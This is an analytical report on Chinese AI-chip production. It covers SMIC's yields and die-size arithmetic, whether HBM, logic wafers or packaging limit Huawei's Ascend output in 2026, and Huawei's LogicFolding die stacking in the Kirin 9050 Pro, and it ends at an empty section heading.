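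A few extra weeks matter because engineers improve a process by changing something, waiting for the wafers and testing the result. If a batch of wafers took 13 weeks, they could complete four such rounds in a year, each building on the last, but at 17 weeks they could complete only three. Factories recover some of the lost time by running many experiments in parallel and inspecting wafers along the way, but some faults show up only when the finished chip is tested. SMIC therefore learns more slowly, even though more can go wrong in its process.

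### How yield falls with die size

A speck of dust, a broken line or a missing via can ruin a die. If such defects land at random across the wafer, the share of dies with none is

Y = exp(−D × A)

where Y is the yield, D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the die. The average die receives D × A defects, and the exponential is the probability that a particular die receives none. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a design that yielded 50% would yield 25% at twice the size.

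Epoch AI illustrates the effect with Huawei's Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone processor that SMIC makes on N+2. It assumes a yield of 70%, which implies about 0.26 defects per cm². The table applies the same defect density to larger dies. It uses a standard approximation for the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer of diameter d:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

| Die | Area | Dies on a 300 mm wafer | Yield | Good dies | Working silicon |
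|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | about 460 | 70% | about 320 | 44,000 mm² |
| Ascend 950 logic die | 400 mm² | about 143 | 35% | about 50 | 20,000 mm² |
| Ascend 910C logic die | 665 mm² | about 80 | 18% | about 14 | 9,500 mm² |
| Near the maximum size | 800 mm² | about 65 | 12% | about 8 | 6,500 mm² |

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how extra masks affect yield. If every mask adds the same number of defects, going from 87 masks to 115 raises D from 0.26 to 0.34. The phone processor's yield then falls from 70% to 62%, which means 11% fewer good dies. The yield of the 400 mm² die falls from 35% to 25%, or 28% fewer good dies. Multi-patterning therefore reduces yield much more for AI chips than for phone chips, even on the same production line.

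Alignment errors don't follow the formula, because they tend to affect many dies at once. In imec's test layer, the end of a block could be off by at most 8 nm in either direction. Alignment and random variation together used up about 6 nm of that, even with all the blocks on a single EUV mask. Three immersion masks each have their own alignment error, and all three have to stay within the margin.

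Real defects also tend to cluster, so that several land on one die and leave its neighbors clean. This makes large dies less hopeless than the simple formula suggests. A common variant that allows for clustering is

Y = (1 + D × A / α)^−α

where a smaller α means more clustering. With α at 2 and the phone processor still at 70%, the yields become 41% for the 400 mm² die, 26% for 665 mm² and 22% for 800 mm².

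### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

These figures support Epoch AI's view that Huawei shrank the Ascend's logic dies to improve yield. At the assumed defect density, a wafer gives enough good dies for about 25 Ascend 950s but only 7 Ascend 910Cs, with two dies in each chip. Each 950 has 40% less silicon than a 910C, but the wafer yields about twice as much working silicon in total.

The larger die made more sense while TSMC, which had long experience with 7 nm production, supplied many of the dies. When Huawei had to rely on SMIC instead, it also moved to the newer N+3 process. Nobody outside the two companies knows N+3's defect density, but it could well have been higher than N+2's at first.

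The advantage of smaller dies depends on how many defects there are. If SMIC could make the 665 mm² die with a 40% yield, the defect density would be about 0.14 per cm², and smaller dies would give only about 1.5 times as much working silicon per wafer. That is still a large gain for a company short of good wafers, so Epoch AI's explanation does not depend on its 70% assumption. But with smaller dies, Huawei needs more packages and more connections between chips to use the same amount of silicon.

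### Selling dies that partly work

An AI die consists largely of identical computing units, so a manufacturer can switch off a faulty unit and still sell the die. Yield then depends on how many faults the product can tolerate and where they fall, since a defect in the circuits that all the units share may still ruin the die.

Suppose that repeated units cover 80% of the die and that Huawei can sell a die with one defect in that part, but none in the remaining 20%. At 0.26 defects per cm², the results would be as follows:

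| Die | Perfect dies | Dies with at most one tolerable defect | Sellable dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mm² | 35% | 65% | about 93 |
| 665 mm² | 18% | 42% | about 34 |

The larger die gains more from this, so the smaller die's advantage falls from 2.1 times as much sellable silicon to about 1.6 times. The actual benefit depends on Huawei's design, which may have more or fewer spare units. Spare units also have a drawback, because the designer has to include them on every die but advertise the performance of a chip without them.

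This makes reported yields hard to compare. A Reuters report, as summarized by Design & Reuse, defines yield as the proportion of chips that come off the line fully functional. By that definition, the 665 mm² die in the example has a yield of 18%, although its maker could sell 42% of the dies.

### What people have reported about SMIC

SMIC doesn't publish yields for its advanced processes. The public figures come from unnamed sources, analysts' models and rumors, often through several outlets.

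The Financial Times supplied some of the most widely repeated figures. In February 2024 it compared SMIC's prices and yields with TSMC's, using information from people connected to Chinese chip designers. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* recounts the comparison. Asia Times added estimates from chip engineers the same week. A year later the Financial Times, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, reported that the Ascend 910C's yield had doubled. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100* quotes the passage. GZERO Media's *The US is thwarting Huawei's chip ambitions* includes a lower figure that Reuters gave in late 2024.

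For the process that these reports call 5 nm, TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeats an account from industry sources. Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* quotes consultant Sam Wang's estimates for three Huawei chips, from a phone processor to a large AI accelerator. The highest figure comes from an online tipster, but Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent claims tipster* notes that another tipster's source called it made up.

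| Date | Product or process | Reported yield or price | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | SMIC 7 nm | Yield less than a third of TSMC's | Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware |
| February 2024 | SMIC 7 nm and 5 nm | Prices 40 to 50% above TSMC's | Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware |
| February 2024 | SMIC 7 nm; 5 nm | 50%; 30 to 40% | Chip engineers, via Asia Times |
| Late 2024 | Ascend 910C | 20% | Reuters, via GZERO Media |
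| February 2025 | Ascend 910C | Close to 40%, up from 20% a year earlier | Financial Times, via Wccftech |
| March 2025 | SMIC 5 nm | A third of TSMC's yield; wafers up to 50% dearer | Industry sources, via TrendForce |
| Undated | Three Huawei chips, 7 nm class | 46% to 25% | Sam Wang's estimates, via Lapedus |
| Undated | Three Huawei chips, 5 nm class | 36% to 15% | Sam Wang's estimates, via Lapedus |
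| Undated | SMIC 5 nm | 60 to 70% | Disputed rumor, via Wccftech |
| 2026 | Kirin 9020 | 70% | Assumption by Epoch AI |

Several rows may come from the same few people. A Korean article reposted on SemiWiki also gives a yield one-third of TSMC's and a price 50% higher, quoting the securities analyst Park Yoo-ak's expectations for SMIC's 5 nm process. Repetition in later articles therefore adds little confidence. What the reports meant by "5 nm" is also unclear, because N+3, the process SMIC introduced in 2025, is less dense than any commercial 5 nm process.

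The figures for the 910C are more specific, but it is unclear what they measure. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* says that SMIC made the chip on N+2, yet many 910C dies came from TSMC. The 40% could describe SMIC's dies alone, a mixture of both companies' dies, or finished packages. If it describes SMIC's dies, it implies 0.14 defects per cm². The earlier 20% implies 0.24, close to the 0.26 that follows from Epoch AI's assumption about the phone chip.

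The later evidence is mostly qualitative. In September 2025, the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) still described SMIC's 7 nm-class yields as poor. It attributed this to the process's immaturity, export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as the Ascend's. SMIC gave these dies only a small share of its advanced capacity because phone processors made better business sense.

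The price reports are even harder to interpret because they don't specify whether SMIC's 40 to 50% premium is per wafer or per working chip. If it is per wafer, and SMIC's yield is a third of TSMC's, each working chip costs 4.2 to 4.5 times as much as TSMC's. That would be consistent with the estimate from engineers cited by Asia Times, who said that 5 nm chips made with DUV could cost several times as much as those made with EUV. If the premium is per working chip, the price already includes the cost of the faulty ones, and the disadvantage is far smaller.

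### An unprofitable process can still run

Reuters' sources said advanced chips need a yield above 70% to be commercially viable. But the Financial Times reported that the Ascend line first became profitable at a yield of about 40%. The yield needed varies by product because it depends on the size of the die and the price of the chip.

For AI chips, even a low yield adds little to the price. Suppose an N+3 wafer costs $20,000 and gives 50 good dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. The logic dies then cost $800 per chip, or 4% of the roughly $20,000 price that Epoch AI assumes for the version with faster memory. If the yield fell by half, they would cost $1,600. Huawei also has to pay for memory, packaging and design, but faulty logic dies alone are unlikely to make the chip unprofitable. The bigger problem is that SMIC's output is limited, and at half the yield each chip would use twice as much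 of it.

SMIC as a whole is making money. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $3.19 billion, a gross margin of 29.9% and an operating profit of $710 million, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Its factories ran at 97.3% of capacity. These results are weak evidence about N+3, because most of SMIC's wafers use older processes. Figures in 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) work out to average revenue of about $2,300 per 300 mm wafer's worth of silicon, far below the $20,000 in the example.

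A loss on advanced chips could easily go unnoticed in these accounts. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC lost $1,000 on each one, it would lose $180 million a quarter, compared with a gross profit of $953 million. Depreciation on buildings and machines makes up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales. SMIC has already bought these buildings and machines, so a wafer can sell at an accounting loss and still bring in more cash than it costs to process.

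The Chinese government can cover a loss if it values the chips enough. Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, wondered in 2024 whether SMIC's 5 nm plans were only a demonstration for the government, but added, "If money is no object, then it might happen." Similarly, Patel and colleagues think ASML's NXT:1980 machines can make 7 nm-class chips and probably finer ones if someone ignores or subsidizes the poor throughput and yield.

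Subsidies can't make up for a process that produces almost no working dies. At one defect per cm², less than 2% of 400 mm² dies would work, or about 2.6 per wafer. Making 100,000 Ascend 950s would then take about 76,000 wafers, more than a month of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues estimated. At 0.26 defects per cm², it would take about 4,000 wafers. N+3 clearly produces enough working dies, since Huawei sells phones and AI chips made with it. N+4 could still produce too few, at least for large dies.

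SMIC could resolve most of the disagreement by disclosing how many good Ascend 950 dies it gets from a wafer, and whether that count includes dies with faulty units. About 50 perfect dies would match Epoch AI's assumption, while more than 80 would match the 40% reported for the 910C. Separate revenue and cost figures for N+2 and N+3 would show whether SMIC makes money on them. A laboratory could also buy a large sample of Ascend 950s and check how many computing units are switched off on each. This would at least show how much Huawei relies on selling imperfect dies.

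## Whether logic wafers, memory or packaging limits the number of AI chips

A poor yield at SMIC reduces the number of finished AI chips only if Huawei runs out of logic dies before it runs out of anything else. Each chip also needs memory and a place on a packaging line, so

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good logic dies / dies per chip, memory stacks / stacks per chip, packages the lines can assemble)

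Analysts at Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis think HBM is the scarcest input in China, while Huawei's executives say the country has too little advanced chipmaking capacity.

### What the largest designers used in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its 3 to 5 nm logic wafers. It started from the number of chips each company sold and added changes in stock for Nvidia and AMD. It then used die sizes, yields and memory capacities to calculate how many wafers and packages and how much memory those chips required, and divided these amounts by world supply. It also shifted the supply periods to allow for the weeks between making each part and shipping the chip.

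| Input | Basis for world supply | Supply for 2025's chips | Share used by the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 nm logic | TSMC's revenue divided by wafer prices, scaled up to include other foundries | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| HBM | Micron's figures for the size of the market | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS | Industry estimates of monthly capacity | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | over 90% |

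The four companies therefore used about 400,000 logic wafers and more than 520,000 packaging wafers. Packaging takes more wafers because each interposer has to be large enough to hold the memory as well as the logic.

The 90% figure for packaging is better evidence of a shortage than the one for HBM. Few other products use HBM or CoWoS, so AI companies would take most of the supply even in a glut. Epoch AI compared packaging use with capacity, so a share above 90% means the lines were nearly full. It compared HBM use with the value of the market, which doesn't show whether memory factories could have made more. High HBM prices are better evidence that memory was short.

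Logic was different because phone and laptop makers used most of the wafers, and AI companies could outbid them. But Epoch AI counted 3 nm (N3) and 5 nm wafers together, and spare 5 nm wafers can't be used for a chip that needs N3. In 2025 most AI chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell and Amazon's Trainium2, used 5 nm-class processes. If N3 made up 40% of the combined supply, making the same 400,000 wafers entirely on N3 would take 30% of its output, compared with 12% of the combined total. Once most new AI chips moved to N3 in 2026, those wafers ran short too.

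### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and only 6% at the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges that most favor Huawei.

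Epoch AI matched each Ascend model to the memory that Huawei could get for it. In the table, the H100-equivalents follow from a rating of about 0.5 for the Ascend 950 and 0.77 for the 910C. The 910C's rating comes from the totals in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
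| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | about 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 870,000 |

Only about a seventh of the computing power would come from chips with Chinese HBM.

The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's expectations, but it may be too high. Epoch AI took the figure of 750,000 950PRs from a news report of Huawei's planned shipments. In September 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said the volume of 950PRs on the market was still small, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). He expected large systems built with the 950DT to ship in quantity only at the end of the year or in early 2027. If Huawei made half the planned 950PRs, its output would fall to about 1.1 million chips, or 690,000 H100-equivalents.

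### Where the memory comes from

The stockpile dates from late 2024. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung alone sent China 7 million stacks between those dates, and they put China's total at 13 million. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of these, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 GB a stack. It then subtracts the memory used for the 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei had already made, assuming that a fifth of packages failed in assembly. This leaves about 45 million gigabytes, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 would have left enough of the stockpile unused for 150,000 more. Huawei can't use these older stacks in the 950DT, which needs faster memory.

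For new HBM, Huawei depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (the ordinary working memory in computers and phones). In Epoch AI's model, a smaller company, XMC, adds about a tenth as much. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will go from using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 two years later. Little of the first increase reaches customers in 2026, because a memory wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. A chip finished in December contains memory from wafers that CXMT started in July, when it was probably starting about 20,000 a month for HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and that rivals such as Cambricon get the rest.

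CXMT has plenty of DRAM capacity and uses less than 9% of it for HBM. The difficulty is converting production lines to HBM, which needs vertical connections through each die and a reliable way to stack the dies. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT can still buy the equipment for those connections from Japanese suppliers. They consider the conversion inevitable, though well-designed sanctions could slow it.

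Huawei avoids the HBM shortage with the 950PR. Huawei calls the chip's memory a proprietary type of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. The 950PR's memory supplies 1.6 terabytes a second, half the bandwidth of the 910C's. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models, which largely explains why they expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate for that year would be 750,000.

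Smuggling is the least certain source. Epoch AI estimated the quantity from unusual jumps in revenue at CoAsia and Faraday, two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to China, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped by September 2025. A year later, The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* cited people in the industry who said Chinese chipmakers were relying increasingly on the grey market and typically paying several times the price elsewhere. If the distributors charged more than $15 per gigabyte, they sold less HBM than Epoch AI estimated.

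### From scarce memory to weaker chips

With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about one two-hundredth of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and one hundredth in 2028. Epoch AI gets these figures by multiplying Nvidia's advantages in usable memory and in computing power per gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

The memory gap shrinks because CXMT makes more HBM and wastes less of it. The gap in computing power per gigabyte grows partly because of how the two companies design their chips. Epoch AI expects the first 950DTs to have 96 GB of memory. The 960DT, due in early 2027, will have 288 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. The 960DT will have three times the memory but only twice the performance, so it will have a third less computing power per gigabyte.

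Epoch AI assumes that the 2028 version of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have 256 GB of memory, though early reports said it would have a terabyte and later ones as little as 192 GB. With a terabyte, Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte would be only about 2.3 times, and memory would still account for most of the gap in 2028. The expected shift from a memory limit to a performance limit therefore depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia puts in each chip.

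Epoch AI also estimated how many AI chips Huawei could make with more memory. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, China would start 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

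### The Council on Foreign Relations estimate

McGuire reached a similar result by extending published production figures instead of counting memory. The table's 2% is half his high-case figure, which assumes twice as many Huawei chips.

| Estimates for 2026 | Epoch AI | McGuire, median case | McGuire, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips | 1.5 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Share that are Ascend 950s | 71% | 50% | 50% |
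| Nvidia's AI chips | 5.9 million | 6.75 million | 6.75 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | under 4% | about 2% | about 4% |

McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 2.5 times as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, and that Nvidia would make 50% more. Epoch AI derived both companies' output mainly from their memory supplies. The two estimates support each other on the size of the gap between the companies' output, but McGuire's does not test whether HBM causes it.

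McGuire's median case probably starts too low. He assumed 400,000 Huawei chips in 2025 and cited a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000. But Patel and colleagues expected 805,000 that year and said a reported figure of 200,000 was significantly wrong. Their estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 was for 2026 and covered only the 910Cs that Huawei could make with Chinese HBM. McGuire's high case, which assumed 800,000 chips in 2025, fits the later evidence better.

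### Huawei's statements on capacity

At Huawei's conference in Shanghai on 17 September 2026, Xu said the company lacked the capacity to meet demand even in China and would sell only small quantities abroad, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. He urged suppliers to work faster and produce more. UDN's *華為：AI晶片三年後供需平衡 堅持走NPO路線 推動產業標準* reports that he expected the global supply of AI chips to match demand only in 2029, and China's supply perhaps later. "Capacity" in these remarks could mean logic, memory or packaging.

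Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, was more specific twelve days later. He told reporters that "Advanced semiconductor capacity remains very limited in China" and that Ascend chips draw on the same capacity as phone chips, according to The Indian Express. Phone processors don't use HBM, so he must have meant logic wafers. But Huxiu reports that he also said capacity was tight but broadly enough for current phone shipments.

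Outside observers also blame SMIC's limited 7 nm-class capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call it a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Tom's Hardware attributes Huawei's shortage to SMIC's failure to increase 7 nm-class production.

Recent price rises are evidence of a memory shortage. The Standard reports that Huawei raised its indicated price for a 950DT card by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), because of the cost of HBM. The new price is almost twice what Epoch AI had assumed. The price of the 950PR also rose by a third, from about 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, although it probably has no standard HBM. More expensive DRAM could explain part of that rise, since Yu said memory prices had added an average of $200 to the cost of each phone. A shortage of logic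 dies could also explain it.

Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Patel and colleagues point out that in 2025 China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines. Huawei still had a large stock of TSMC dies then, which Patel and colleagues expected to run out by about June 2026, three months before Xu and Yu spoke.

### How many wafers 1.5 million chips need

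If all 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950s, with two 400 mm² dies each, Huawei needs 3 million good dies a year, or 250,000 a month. At 50 good dies per wafer, SMIC has to start 5,000 wafers a month. At 14 good dies, a yield of only 10%, it has to start about 18,000.

Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and finer processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. On those figures, Huawei's Ascend AI chips would need between 8% and 30% of the 2026 capacity, so they are very unlikely to exhaust it on their own.

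Phones may need as many wafers as AI chips do. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin processors since August 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*. That is about 2.7 million devices a month, which would take about 8,400 wafers a month if each wafer yields 320 good phone dies. The new Kirin 9050 Pro stacks two dies, so putting a chip of this kind in every device would take about 17,000 wafers a month.

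Other Chinese companies also design AI chips. Nine of them have sold about 1.2 million to date, according to ChinaTalk, close to Huawei's 1.25 million, though foreign foundries may have made some of the nine companies' chips. The table is based on the assumption that the companies other than Huawei now need as many SMIC wafers as Huawei does for its Ascend chips.

| Wafers a month | Low estimate | High estimate |
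|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips | 5,000 | 18,000 |
| Other Chinese AI chips | 5,000 | 18,000 |
| Huawei's phones and other devices | 8,400 | 17,000 |
| Total | 18,400 | 53,000 |
| SMIC's estimated capacity in 2026 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

Even the high estimate fits within the 2026 capacity, though it exceeds the 45,000 SMIC had at the start of the year. If a fifth of AI chip packages also failed, the high estimate would rise to about 62,000. SMIC would therefore run out of advanced capacity overall only if yields were very poor and demand was high, or if its capacity were well below the SemiAnalysis estimate.

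But SMIC's advanced capacity includes N+2 and N+3, and Huawei needs N+3 for the Ascend 950 and the logic die of its newest phone chip. If SMIC could run N+3 on only a third of its advanced lines, it could process 20,000 N+3 wafers a month, while Huawei's own products could need 13,000 to 26,000. Yu could then be right that capacity is tight, even if SMIC has room on N+2.

SMIC's published results don't show whether logic wafers, memory or packaging limits the number of AI chips, because they combine advanced and older processes. In the second quarter of 2026, SMIC added capacity for 8,000 more 300 mm wafers a month and ran its factories at 93.7% of capacity, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand*. But the growth came mostly from supporting parts such as power-management chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and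 hikes wafer prices*. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) describes similar demand in the third quarter.

Huawei's earlier plans would also have required a modest number of wafers. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that the company planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026. Those dies would make at most 800,000 two-die chips and, at 50 good dies per wafer, require about 2,700 wafers a month. Either Huawei raised its target later or Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

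### Phones or AI chips

Another clue is how much revenue Huawei could get from a wafer by making AI chips or phone processors. If a wafer yields 50 good AI dies, it makes 25 Ascend 950PRs, which would sell for about $300,000 in total. The same wafer could instead make processors for 320 phones, which would sell for about $200,000 in total at Huawei's average price of $628. If the wafer yields only 14 good AI dies, it makes 7 AI chips, worth about $84,000.

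If yields were good and wafers were the only limit on Ascend production, Huawei would have a strong reason to move wafers from phones to AI chips. Patel and colleagues argue that this would not leave China short of phones, because Xiaomi and Oppo can still use TSMC. Yet Huawei's phone shipments in China rose 13% in the first eight months of 2026, while the market shrank by 7%. This suggests that Huawei either has enough wafers or gets few good AI dies from each one. The inference is rough, because higher revenue does not always mean higher profit, and Huawei may want to protect its phone brand even if that lowers its profit.

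### Hua Hong's new lines

Huali Microelectronics, part of the Hua Hong group, is set to join SMIC in making 7 nm chips in China. The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* reports that Huali is preparing the process in Shanghai with Huawei's help and plans a capacity of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. The chip designer Biren has already used the process for prototypes. The News International's *AI chip race* adds that Huali plans a larger expansion later.

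Even a small line making 4,000 wafers a month could let Huali supply 1.2 million two-die chips a year if each wafer yielded 50 good dies, or about 340,000 if it yielded 14. A new factory is likely to start nearer the lower figure, and the extra dies would become AI chips only if memory supply also grew.

Patel and colleagues also describe factories they believe Huawei owns, and cite reports that these could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. That does not seem to have happened. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware still described SMIC as the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class logic.

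### Packaging failures

Epoch AI notes that if packaging or logic ran out before HBM, its estimates of Huawei's output from Chinese memory would become upper limits.

Packaging yield also affects how many chips Huawei can make from its memory. At the 80% yield that Epoch AI assumes, Huawei has to assemble almost 1.9 million packages to get 1.5 million good ones. The failures waste about 375,000 sets of memory and 750,000 logic dies. At a 90% yield, the same materials would make 12.5% more chips, or about 190,000. That is nearly as many as Huawei's entire expected supply of 950DTs with Chinese HBM.

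### Evidence from the two versions of the Ascend 950

Memory almost certainly limits production of the 950DT. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 of them in 2026, which would take 800,000 good dies if a fifth of the packages failed. Even at 14 good dies per wafer, SMIC could make that many dies from fewer than 5,000 wafers a month.

What limits production of the 950PR is less clear. It uses the same logic die as the 950DT, so Huawei can use dies for which it has no HBM to make 950PRs, as long as it has enough of the slower memory and packaging capacity. If logic dies were plentiful, 950PRs should be too. Xu's remark that volumes were still small is therefore the best public evidence that HBM is not the only limit. But Huawei might also be saving dies for the 950DT, which sells for three times as much.

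Huawei's inventories would show which explanation is right. A growing stock of tested logic dies would mean that memory or packaging was limiting production, while unused HBM would point to a shortage of logic or packaging. The companies don't publish these figures, so outsiders have to rely on sales and prices. If Huawei sold close to 750,000 950PRs in 2026 while the 950DT stayed scarce, that would support Epoch AI's view. If the grey-market price of HBM fell and both versions were still hard to buy, SMIC's N+3 output would be the more likely limit.

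## Whether stacking two dies can replace a denser process

SMIC's N+3 may remain the densest process available to Huawei for several years, so Huawei is trying to fit more transistors into the same footprint by stacking them. Its method, LogicFolding, splits a circuit across two dies and joins the dies face to face. This requires no new lithography machines, but it uses more wafers. The first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in September 2026 and performs well for a phone processor. An AI chip is harder to fold because it is larger, hotter and more dependent on external memory.

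### How folding shortens a wire

A digital circuit stores bits in flip-flops and does its calculations in the gates between them. A signal has to leave one flip-flop, pass through the gates and reach the next flip-flop before the clock ticks again. The slowest of these routes, the critical path, limits the clock speed. Much of its delay comes from wires, whose resistance and capacitance both grow with length:

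wire delay ∝ resistance × capacitance ∝ length²

Halving a wire's length therefore cuts its delay to a quarter. Designers can also speed up a long wire by inserting buffers, small amplifiers that restore the signal, but these take up area and use energy.

With LogicFolding, designers split a block across two dies. Two gates that would have been on opposite sides of the block can then sit one almost directly above the other, joined by a short vertical connection. Signals take less time to travel between them, so designers can raise the clock speed, or keep the same speed and lower the voltage.

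The connections have to be very dense, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two dies directly, without solder. The pads are 1.5 micrometres (µm) apart, about twice the 0.72 µm pitch of the top wires on each die. He Tingbo wants the two pitches to match eventually, because signals could then reach a pad without detours.

AMD's 3D V-Cache also uses copper bonding, but it adds a separate die of cache (fast on-chip memory) to an already complete processor die. Its pads are 9 µm apart, so Huawei's spacing allows 36 times as many connections in the same area. Dividing a single logic block is much harder to engineer than stacking complete blocks, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*.

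The Tom's Hardware article *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* compares the companies' bonding pitches. Huawei's figures come from its own paper.

| Company | Current or recent pitch | Planned pitch |
|---|---|---|
| AMD (first 3D V-Cache) | 9 µm | |
| Intel (Foveros Direct) | 9 µm | 3 µm |
| TSMC (SoIC) | 6 µm | 4.5 µm by 2029 |
| Huawei (Kirin 9050 Pro) | 1.5 µm | 1 µm in 2027, 0.72 µm about two years later |

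### Inside the Kirin 9050 Pro

At the launch on 7 September, Huawei said the chip had about 55% more transistors per square millimetre than the Kirin 9030 Pro. It also said that, for the same performance, the neural processing unit (NPU, the part that runs AI models) used 66% less power, the graphics processor 58% less and the fast processor core 41% less, according to Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026).

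In October Geekerwan, a Chinese channel that tests phone chips, published a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, which a laboratory had sliced open. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the compute die uses N+3 and the second die N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. About 80,000 vertical connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), run through the lower die to link the upper die to the substrate beneath. Together with the empty space required around them, they take up about 8% of the lower die's usable area.

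The teardown shows less folding of logic than Huawei's description suggests. Most major blocks span both dies, but the execution units are mainly on top, with their caches directly below. The lower die also holds many of the chip's outside connections. This arrangement keeps the hottest circuits on the better process and shortens the route to the cache. However, it is closer to AMD's approach than to a design that divides the calculating gates between two layers. He Tingbo describes the first version as deliberately conservative, with folding only along selected critical paths. A more detailed teardown would have to trace individual paths to show how much logic crosses the bond.

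Critics also doubt that the idea is new. Tom's Hardware reports that the analyst Ian Cutress called Huawei's tau scaling theory a repackaging of what the industry has always done. According to TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, similar ideas have existed for five decades but gained little ground because of cost and heat. Huawei's achievement would be to make such chips in volume at a very fine pitch.

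In Geekerwan's tests, Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro beat Google's Tensor G6, which TSMC makes on N3P, in multi-core processing and graphics efficiency, according to HK01's *華為麒麟9050 Pro超預期？*. Its efficiency in some games came close to that of Apple's A19 Pro, although one of the games ran only at a low resolution on Huawei's phone. The research firm Bernstein puts Huawei's phone chips about three years behind Apple's, down from four for the previous generation, ITHome reports.

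Huawei's most prominent performance figure, a 42% gain, overstates the progress made in one generation. TrendForce's *Huawei, Xiaomi Unveil New Foldables on Same Day* (2026) explains that the figure compares the Mate XT 2 phone with a predecessor that used the older Kirin 9020. Huawei gives a gain of 31% for the Mate 90 Pro Max, whose predecessor used the Kirin 9030 Pro.

### Where the power savings come from

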